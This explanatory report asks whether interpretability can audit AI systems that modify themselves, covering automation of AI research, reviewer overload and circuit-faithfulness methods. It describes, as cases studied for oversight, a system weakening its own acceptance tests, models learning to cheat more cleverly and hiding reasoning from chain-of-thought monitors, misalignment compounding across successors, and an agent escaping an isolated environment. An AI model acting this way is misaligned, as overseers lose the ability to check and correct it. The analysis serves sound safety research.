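# Can interpretability audit AI systems that modify their own designs?

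## What does it mean to audit an AI system that changes itself?

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by examining its internal computation. Tests that only score a model's outputs may not reveal why it gives those outputs. Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and the difference may show up only on an input that nobody thought to try. An auditor who could determine those reasons from the model's internals would not need to find that input first.

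Interpretability methods were developed on models that stay fixed. Some AI systems now rewrite their own instructions, add to their own memory or retrain on data they gathered themselves. At some of the companies that build the largest models, AI systems also write most of the new code. An audit that was correct about an earlier version of a system can therefore be wrong about the version now running.

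### Explaining a model from the inside

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each input.

A single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that they take to represent one concept, such as "plural noun" or "text in French". To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour.

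In a hypothetical example, a small model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and predicts "are" as the next word, although the nearest noun is singular. An analyst proposes an explanation of which parts of the model produce this behaviour and how. According to the explanation, a plural-subject feature becomes active at the word "keys". One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then carries that feature to the last word, where it raises the score of "are". The analyst can test this by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution or replacing it with a neutral value. If the explanation is right, ablating that head should eliminate the preference for "are", and ablating most other heads should make little difference.

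The explanation could sound right and still be wrong if, for example, the head only marks which noun came first and another component works out that the noun is plural. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produces the behaviour. An audit is an examination, by someone other than the system itself, that supports or rejects a stated claim about the system. A model's own account of its reasoning is therefore not an audit, though it may be evidence in one.

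### Four kinds of self-modification

Self-modification means a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own code, memory, tools, weights or training process. A reminder that an agent writes for its current task and then discards does not count. Lasting changes fall into four kinds, which create different problems for an auditor.

The mildest form of self-modification is editing the harness or the memory. A harness is the code, prompts, tools and tests around a model that turn it into an agent, and an agent with permission to edit those files can change how it works without changing its weights. The system may also change its own weights, for instance by collecting examples of its mistakes and training on the corrections. A more extensive form is designing a successor, where the system decides what model to build next, what data to use and what objective to pursue. A system may also change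 its update mechanism, the procedure that proposes, tests and accepts all the other changes.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give these changes a notation. They write *h* for the policy, meaning whatever carries out the tasks: the model together with its prompts, memory, skills and tools. *B* is the inductive bias, the set of choices that govern how the policy learns, such as the training objective, the rules for selecting data and the optimisation procedure. *U* is the function that revises *B*. With *t* counting the cycles of improvement, one cycle is

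$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t,\ \text{new experience})$$

$$(B_{t+1},\ U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t,\ h_{t+1},\ \text{feedback})$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process. In the top line the system learns, under its current way of learning. In the bottom line it revises that way of learning, and *U* stands on both sides of the equation: the procedure for making revisions is among the things it can revise.

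The survey illustrates this with three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The first changes *h* by writing itself a standing instruction to run the tests first, which it keeps after trying it on coding tasks set aside for the purpose. The second changes *B* by revising the rule that picks its training examples, so that later training contains more corrected cases of missed tests. The third changes *U* by replacing the procedure that produces such rules. The old procedure counted failures and adjusted the rule directly, while the new one searches over several candidate rules. The agent keeps the new procedure only if trial cycles of improvement turn out better.

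Harness edits, memory edits and new weights normally belong to *h*, while the design of a successor falls largely under *B*. The update mechanism is roughly *U*, though the survey's *U* is a little narrower because it covers only revisions to *B*. Changes are classified by function, not file type. For example, the same folder might hold one prompt with instructions for the agent's tasks and another for choosing its training data. Only the second is part of *B*, so an auditor can't identify the kind of change just from knowing which file changed.

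Pu and colleagues call a process recursive self-improvement if a system learns from experience, revises on its own how it learns, and revises and reuses the procedure behind those revisions, all with the aim of lasting gains in performance. Their definition still allows people to approve the changes. The condition on reuse is strict enough to exclude Promptbreeder, a program that evolves prompts along with the instructions for mutating them, because its outermost procedure stays fixed.

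### How much of this exists

Small research systems already make most of these changes. Pu and colleagues review agents that make lasting edits to their prompts, memories, tools and weights, and a few, such as Hyperagents, that can edit their own improvement procedure. They caution that including a system in their survey does not mean it meets the strict definition.

The figures on AI designing its successors come mostly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement differently, as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*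 describes a stock-market filing that reports a share above 90% for September.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, and does not state how much of the code goes into production without human edits. The company also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. Even an exact count would measure who wrote the code more than who controlled the work, since an engineer who sets the goal and reviews the result still decides what to build.

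A better measure for this purpose is the share of research that Claude "leads", which Anthropic puts at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none of the measured work reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic names weaknesses in such measurements, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

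In one Anthropic study, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but a group of Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

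Anthropic also took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. Because Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, we can use these figures to compare models with each other, but not with researchers.

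Outside observers put the limit in about the same place. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The restriction to disclosed systems matters because they also find that the leading laboratories publish no systematic figures on how much of their research is automated, or on how much of the improvement in their models came from AI-generated ideas.

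METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked more closely in an eleven-week assessment, which CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* summarises. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it called that figure uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

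The position may not last. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this conclusion on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the passage with some scorn for the company's motives.

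### What an audit claims

An auditor can support or reject a claim only if it is specific. The claim should state that explanation *E* is faithful for behaviour *P* of version *t* on inputs *D*. In the example of the keys, *E* is the account of the plural feature and the attention head, *P* is the choice of "are" after a plural subject, *t* is the model and harness on a given date, and *D* might be two thousand sentences with a singular noun between subject and verb. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the auditor also has to say how to measure it and how much is enough.

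Suppose the model now retrains itself on a fresh batch of text and still picks "are" every time on the same two thousand sentences. The old explanation may still hold, or training may have built a second route from "keys" to "are" and the attention head may now contribute nothing. Testing outputs cannot distinguish these cases because the outputs are identical. The statement about version *t*+1 is therefore a new claim, even if only the version number in it has changed. The evidence about version *t* supports it only if the update left the computation behind *P* unchanged on *D*. That condition also concerns the internals, and someone has to establish it, either by repeating the original test on the new version or by showing that the update could not have affected the parts in question.

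How much of the earlier audit still applies depends on the kind of change. Editing the harness leaves the weights unchanged, so the same input produces the same computation. But if the edit adds a new instruction before every task, the model's inputs change, and the audit covered only the original inputs, *D*. If the weights change, the attention head is still there but may do a different job. A successor with a different architecture may have no such head, in which case the old explanation doesn't describe any part of it.

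A change to the update mechanism is harder to detect, because the running model may not change at all. Suppose an auditor relies on a faithfulness test that is part of the acceptance procedure and that every new version must pass. If the system revises the procedure in a way that weakens the test, later versions will still pass and the log will show no failure. Pu and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence at different levels. For a single update, they want tests of the relevant explanations before and after the change. For a successor, they want evidence that it inherited the change and uses it, followed by new tests of whether the explanations are still faithful. For a new update mechanism, they want proof that the system revised it and then used it, along with tests of whether oversight still works on the updates that follow.

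### Hidden instability

An explanation that passes the usual check may still depend on something that should not matter, or may fail after a change. "Hidden instability" is a convenient name for three different problems of this kind, though it is not a standard term in the literature.

An explanation may vary with the analyst's choices. For example, two analysts could study the same model on the same sentences and find different circuits because one ablates components by setting their output to zero and the other by substituting their average output. Neither would notice the problem without seeing the other's work.

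An explanation may also fail on other inputs. The account of the attention head may hold for "The keys to the cabinet" but break down for questions, or for sentences with three nouns before the verb. Pu and colleagues describe a similar gap in the explanations models give of themselves. In controlled tasks, models' reports about themselves predict their learned behaviour, but in more natural settings their written reasoning can rationalise answers that contradict each other. The researchers conclude that explanations that succeed in controlled settings still need separate tests in natural ones.

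An explanation may also fail after the system changes, as with the retrained model that still picks "are". Only this problem requires a system that changes, but the other two make it harder to diagnose. Suppose an auditor analyses version *t*, then version *t*+1, and finds two different circuits. The difference is evidence that the update altered the mechanism only if a second analysis of version *t* would have found the same circuit as the first. The auditor therefore has to know first how much explanations vary on a model that has not changed.

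## Why might self-modifying systems outrun human inspection?

An auditor comparing version *t* of a system with version *t*+1 needs time before the next change arrives, methods that work on both versions, and some confidence that version *t* was sound. People who doubt that inspection can keep up usually doubt one of these. Some expect changes to come too fast for anyone to review. Others expect AI systems to invent designs that today's methods do not fit. Still others fear that small faults will grow from one successor to the next while people understand each successor less. These arguments often appear together, but they have different premises, so a good answer to one may not answer the others. A separate argument, from mathematical undecidability, concerns what an inspector could prove even with unlimited time.

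### Changes may arrive faster than people can review them

According to the speed argument, AI systems produce changes at a growing rate, human review does not keep pace, and the changes take effect anyway. A growing part of the system then consists of changes that nobody has examined.

Code review has already fallen behind code production at Anthropic. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck". The company concedes that counting lines of code exaggerates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. It explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the steps that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose a change takes four days to write and one day to review. If AI cuts the writing time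 to zero, the process becomes five times faster. After that, only quicker review can speed it up further, so anyone under pressure to go faster will look for ways to shorten the review.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared public code from 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with code from the three quarters to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use, much as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate for those changes, and to 36% for changes with traces of AI use. Reviewers seem to have kept approving changes while paying less attention to each line. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and open-source projects may not resemble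 the leading laboratories. But the paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check the work of AI agents in time.

Reviewers who cannot read everything could read a random sample, but a small sample will probably miss rare faults. Suppose a system makes 1,000 changes, three of them harmful, and reviewers pick 5% (50 changes) at random. The probability that the sample misses all three is

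$$\frac{950}{1000}\times\frac{949}{999}\times\frac{948}{998}\approx 0.857$$

so the chance of catching at least one is about 14%. Even this assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful change whenever they read one. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance falls to about 7%. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one, perfect reviewers would have to read 536 of the 1,000 changes.

Now suppose the system works ten times faster and the reviewers still read 50 changes. If the same share is harmful, there are 30 harmful changes among 10,000. The chance of catching at least one is still about 14%, but nearly all of the 30 will get through.

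Random checks are better at finding widespread problems than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent examiner asks a team to explain its own work without help from AI. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. For rarer failures, they recommend looking for signs of risk.

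Concentrating on the riskiest changes is the best reply to the part of the speed argument that concerns volume. Suppose an auditor flags the 100 changes that touch training data, tests or permissions, and all three harmful changes are among them. Reading 50 of the flagged changes at random gives an 88% chance of catching at least one harmful change, for the same effort as before. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) similarly advises scientists to concentrate on understanding the findings whose failure would do the most harm, in a future where AI verifies findings faster than people can understand them.

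Risk-based review depends on knowing in advance which changes are risky. If auditors read only the flagged changes, they will miss any harmful change that isn't flagged, which is a reason to keep some random checks. The system can also edit the rule that flags risky changes, just as it can edit the acceptance tests, so the auditor has to check that rule first.

Developers can also have AI do some of the reviewing. Anthropic calculated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users. The rest would have had to be caught another way, though automated auditors may do better on other tasks.

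The last premise, that changes take effect without review, depends on developers, who can choose to hold a change back until somebody has examined it. Cybernews reports that OpenAI paused part of its training in September 2026 after an agent reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Bodkin and colleagues propose a scheme in which a team that failed a comprehension audit would have to stop any release that depended on the work until it could explain that work. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried this in practice.

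Slowing down is harder for the industry than for one company. Anthropic would like the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, and says it expects it would slow or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. It can pause alone, but argues that this would mostly change which company is ahead. A reviewer's workload therefore depends partly on agreements between competitors, which need a way to check that each has slowed down.

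The volume of code is already growing, and its reviewers are already under strain. At the leading laboratories, though, it is still mostly a forecast that AI will both make and accept changes without people. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that such figures do not measure understanding. An engineer may step in because the output failed, without knowing why it failed.

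Estimates of how much faster research could become vary enormously. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 news article, cites interviews with AI researchers that suggest progress could become two to 20 times faster. It also reports that Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought raised the possibility of a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within a year. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, objected in the article that AI models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. That objection is much weaker now that Claude writes so much of Anthropic's code, but his other point, that fully automating research would be vastly harder, still stands.

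There is also some dispute about the cause of the recent acceleration. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, describes critics of METR's study who think Anthropic's progress owes more to its fast-growing spending on computing power. An auditor has to examine each new version whatever the cause, but the cause matters for the forecast because growth that depends on spending can slow when spending slows.

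Almost all of this evidence concerns code, which people can read. A system that changes its own weights leaves much more to inspect, and inspection is behind even before the first change. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by a manual process, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

### AI may invent designs that current methods do not fit

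Even unlimited time would not help an auditor whose methods fail on the new system. Today's frontier models are all transformers, networks built around the attention heads described earlier, and much interpretability research assumes that design. If AI systems design successors with a different structure, those successors may lack the components that existing methods analyze.

In *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021, Jacob Cannell argued that "interpretability will fail" as AI systems take over their own design. He drew on the history of computer vision, where researchers wrote rules for recognising edges and shapes by hand until networks that learned their own rules replaced the handwritten ones. People still designed the architecture and the learning algorithm, but Cannell predicted that machines would take over those choices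 too during the 2020s. He expected future systems to reconfigure themselves as their data and computing resources changed.

Quintin Pope replied that self-modifying systems might be easier to interpret than current ones. A transformer passes all its information through one shared channel, which mixes different kinds of computation. The brain has separate regions for vision, hearing and other functions, and Pope expected self-optimising systems to specialise similarly. He also pointed out that neuroscientists have learned a surprising amount about the brain without knowing its learning algorithm. Brain architecture varies little between species, so an expert on human brains can easily adapt to studying squirrel brains. Pope thought good AI designs might similarly resemble one another, which would let auditors reuse most of their methods across designs.

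Pope's most concrete evidence came from experiments on language models. He argued that the parts of a network need a shared internal code because they have to use one another's results, and that the network must eventually translate this code into words. If so, the final translation step should also work on activations from the middle of the network, and researchers had found that it often does. In one experiment, they edited a neuron associated with Paris being the capital of France by subtracting the pattern for "Paris" and adding the one for "London". The model then named London as the French capital, although the technique was not fully reliable.

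Cannell was not persuaded by the comparison with brains. He thought brain regions specialise because long connections are hard to fit in a confined space, a constraint that software on ordinary computers does not face. Readable inputs and outputs also do not guarantee a readable interior. A computer from the 1950s and one from 2021 both have inputs and outputs people understand, but the later one is far harder to understand in depth. He softened his conclusion by describing his post as an exploration of something like the worst case. He worried less about an unfamiliar design that stayed fixed than about one that kept changing quickly, perhaps spread across several organisations.

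By the end, Cannell thought the disagreement came down to three things: how complex self-optimising systems become, how fast the cost of interpreting them grows with that complexity, and how much people are willing to spend. Pope thought developers could influence the cost, for example by training a large model to be easy for smaller models of different designs to imitate, in the hope that people would find it easier to read too. Cannell answered that any such training would itself cost something, and he expected spending on interpretability to stay low.

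Neither Cannell nor Pope had a self-designed system to examine. Cannell extrapolated from the history of machine learning, and Pope from brains and human-designed transformers. Adrian Thompson's 1996 electronics experiment gives Cannell's side some support. Thompson used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell two audio tones apart. Parts of the winning design were not connected to the path between input and output, yet the circuit failed without them because it relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts of the chip. An engineer who read only the wiring diagram would have misunderstood how the circuit worked.

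A more recent case favours a position between the two. Mamba is a human-designed language-model architecture that does not use the transformer's explicit attention. In 2024, Ali and colleagues showed that its computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter interpretability methods built for transformers to use this equivalence. Existing methods may therefore work on a new design, but only after someone adapts them, and an auditor would need those adaptations before the next redesign.

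More than half of the decade Cannell gave for his predicted redesign has passed, but Anthropic noted in June 2026 that the leading models all still use the transformer. The argument that unfamiliar designs will outrun human inspection is therefore still a forecast, and so is Pope's hope for more readable systems.

### Small faults may grow while understanding shrinks

The compounding argument could hold even if changes came slowly and the architecture stayed the same. It starts from misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's June report warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. This would require successors to inherit faults, the faults to grow, and inspection to miss the growth.

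A simple model shows how much depends on the rate of growth. Let $m_0$ be the share of tasks on which the first version misbehaves, and let $g$ be the factor by which that share changes with each successor. After $n$ successors the share is

$$m_n = m_0\, g^n$$

If the first version misbehaves on one task in 10,000 and $g$ is 2, the tenth successor misbehaves on about one task in ten. If $g$ is one half, the tenth successor misbehaves on about one task in ten million. $g$ would vary from one successor to the next, but the argument holds only if it stays above 1 on average.

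Early on, an auditor would struggle to tell the two possibilities apart. With $g$ at 2 and 10,000 test tasks, we would expect one bad case from the first version and two from its successor, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anthropic also worries that it may be impossible to build, integrate and verify the tools needed to tell which trend the models are on.

Measured rates may also be too low. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If developers remove every fault their test detects, only the faults it misses remain. The measured rate could then fall from one successor to the next while the true rate rose.

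Nobody has measured $g$ across a line of AI-designed successors, because no disclosed system designs its own successors. The nearest evidence comes from models that people developed with AI's help, and it is mixed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put $g$ below 1 for that step. This is the judgement of OpenAI's own chief scientist, who adds that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

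Pachocki is more pessimistic about understanding AI. He writes that it is "grown more than designed" and that researchers study it much as neuroscientists study the brain. They can discover small mechanisms inside a model but cannot fully describe how the whole model works. Results also become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, and supervision may teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. OpenAI hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitoring of activations,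 so as written reasoning becomes less reliable, the company will have to rely more on interpretability.

Engineers who hand more of their work to AI might become less able to inspect that work, regardless of the models' internals. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library came away with weaker conceptual understanding and debugging skills than those who did not. These short experiments cannot show how far this effect would go over several generations of AI.

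In his 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on getting one within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

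Progress in interpretability since then has been uneven. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of notes on an essay from January 2026, quotes Amodei as reporting "a great deal of progress" in looking inside Claude. The statements that Anthropic and OpenAI published later that year fall far short of describing a reliable scan. Meanwhile, Bodkin and colleagues quote Amodei as writing in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

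In 2025 Amodei thought it made no sense to require companies to run interpretability tests, because it was unclear what a law should ask for. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to make this compulsory. Such access would let someone other than the developer look for a harmful trend, but it would not provide the missing methods.

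The best reply to the compounding argument is that developers have a chance to correct faults in every successor, by testing it, retraining it or going back to the previous version. If these corrections remove more misbehaviour than each new design adds, $g$ stays below 1. AI may also make the corrections more effective. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the "oversight gap" in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, make continuous monitoring practical and could speed up the development of oversight tools. It could also widen the gap by producing more work to check, involving fewer people and raising the stakes of each decision. Chan and colleagues find little data on which effect is stronger, and they want companies to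 track measures such as how often AI errors get past human review.

An audit can be useful even if the auditor does not fully understand the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that an inability to understand an advanced AI system is itself worth knowing. If an auditor reports that nobody can explain a successor, the developer has a reason to reject it or restrict what it can do. But restrictions can fail, as they did when the agent at OpenAI reached the internet, so a developer who relies on them needs separate evidence that they will work.

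## How is an explanation of a model's internals checked?

An explanation of a model's internals predicts what will happen if someone interferes with the computation. In the earlier example of the keys, interfering with the attention head should weaken the model's preference for "are". Researchers test these predictions by replacing some of the model's activations while it runs and measuring how its output changes.

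A model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The usual measurement is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The larger the difference, the more probable the model makes "are" relative to "is".

### Four ways to test an explanation

The simplest test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, its average output or its output on another prompt. Suppose the component is an attention head thought to make the model prefer "are" to "is" after a plural subject. If ablating the head greatly reduces the logit difference between the two words, the preference depended on the head, but the test doesn't show why. The head might carry the information that the subject is plural, or it might do something the model needs for every sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues,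 2026), therefore recommends also ablating random components of the same size and checking whether the original ablation damages unrelated behaviours.

Activation patching uses a more carefully chosen replacement. The analyst runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", which differ only in number, and copies the head's activations from one run into the other. This can go in either direction. If *Y* is the logit difference, the two effects are

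$$\text{noising} = Y(\text{keys}) - Y(\text{keys, with the head's activations from "key"})$$

$$\text{denoising} = Y(\text{key, with the head's activations from "keys"}) - Y(\text{key})$$

Noising measures how much of the preference for "are" disappears when the head receives the wrong signal, so a large effect shows that the right signal is necessary. Denoising measures how much of the preference the right signal restores by itself, so a large effect shows that it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each carry the full plural signal, noising one of them may change nothing, while denoising either may restore the whole preference. If the model needs both heads, noising either may remove the whole preference, while denoising only one may restore none of it. Analysts can also test a single connection with path patching, which replaces only what one component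 sends to another.

Causal scrubbing, introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The analyst replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. For example, if the head carries only the number of the subject, its activations on "The dogs near the fence" should work just as well as its activations on "The keys to the cabinet". If the behaviour changes little, that is evidence that the explanation has not ignored a distinction that matters on the tested inputs. However, a vague explanation can pass too easily. Someone who claims only that "the whole model matters" allows no replacements, so the behaviour survives intact.

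Interchange interventions test what a group of features represents. They come from causal abstraction theory, which treats an explanation as a small program with named variables. The explanation is right if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the matching features in the model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two-digit addition. The program has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the program on 17 + 25 but set the carry to 0, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The analyst then copies the features that supposedly hold the carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the model also outputs 32, the explanation has correctly predicted a specific wrong answer, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

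The score is the share of such swaps on which the program and the model agree. When the pairs of sums are random, about half the swaps leave the carry unchanged, and an analyst could get those right even with irrelevant features. Mueller and colleagues therefore built half of their test from pairs where the output has to change.

### The usual score for a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The usual faithfulness score is

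$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{baseline})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{baseline})}$$

where *m* is the measurement, such as the average logit difference, and the baseline is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the baseline 0.5 and the circuit 3.3. Then

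$$f = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.80$$

Now suppose a second analyst ablates components by a different method, for instance with averages instead of zeros. The baseline is now 1.5 and the circuit scores 2.5, so

$$f = \frac{2.5 - 1.5}{4.0 - 1.5} = \frac{1.0}{2.5} = 0.40$$

The faithfulness score of a circuit can change with the ablation method, even if the model and the circuit stay the same. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that this sensitivity makes studies hard to compare. An audit claim should therefore name the ablation method as well as the circuit, the behaviour and the inputs. Otherwise an auditor can't compare the scores of two versions of a model.

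The score can also rise above 1. Some components work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out will prefer "are" more strongly than the full model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary scores, which cover circuits of many sizes:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit $C_k$ is the one a method finds when it may keep a share *k* of the model's connections. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. CMD suits an auditor better because an auditor wants to know what the model does, including the parts that worsen its performance.

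The choice of metric can reverse a comparison between methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared a new circuit-finding method with an earlier one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored above the full model. The new method had the higher total for 1 − CMD across the twelve combinations, 9.1 against 1.0 for MAttr.

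Faithfulness alone is not enough, because the whole model, treated as a circuit of itself, always scores 1 but explains nothing. A good circuit should also be minimal, with no unnecessary parts, and complete, with every part the model uses for the behaviour. An analyst can check minimality by removing the circuit's parts one at a time and seeing whether the score falls. One way to check completeness is to remove the whole circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

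In the first example above, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.80. Suppose that removing it from the full model lowers the logit difference only from 4.0 to 3.0, a loss of 1.0 out of a possible 3.5, or about 29%. The circuit can produce most of the behaviour by itself, but so can the rest of the model, so the explanation has left out something that can also produce the behaviour.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour being studied. They add that components outside the circuit may handle edge cases. This is a serious gap for an audit, because the behaviour an auditor most wants to rule out may be one of these edge cases.

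A high average can also hide that a model solves different examples in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure averages over a whole dataset and returns one circuit, without testing whether the model solves every example the same way.

### How a check can mislead

When an analyst patches only one direction in a component's activations instead of all of them, the patch can produce an effect through a path that the model does not normally use. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, *a* and *b*. The first, *a*, is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but no later component uses it. Later components do use *b*, and a higher *b* makes "are" more likely, but *b* is 0 on every normal sentence. The head therefore does not normally affect the choice between "is" and "are".

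An analyst now patches along the direction that runs equally through *a* and *b*. The plural run has the values (1, 0) and the singular run has (0, 0), so patching the plural value along this direction into the singular run gives (½, ½). Because *b* has risen from 0 to ½, the model shifts towards "are". The patch caused this shift by switching on a dormant path, but the analyst could mistake it for evidence of the plural signal. Patching the head's whole output is a useful check on any result of this kind. Here it would have given (1, 0) and had no effect.

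Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition was so broad that it would also reject explanations that seem good, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The error in the example is possible even if both points are right, so the disagreement matters more for how often auditors should expect it in real models.

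Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, by making an important component look unimportant, because language models often have backup components that take over when the main ones stop working. The standard example is how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". A group of attention heads called name movers copies the right name to the output. If an analyst ablates them, backup heads start doing the same job, and the output changes much less than it otherwise would.

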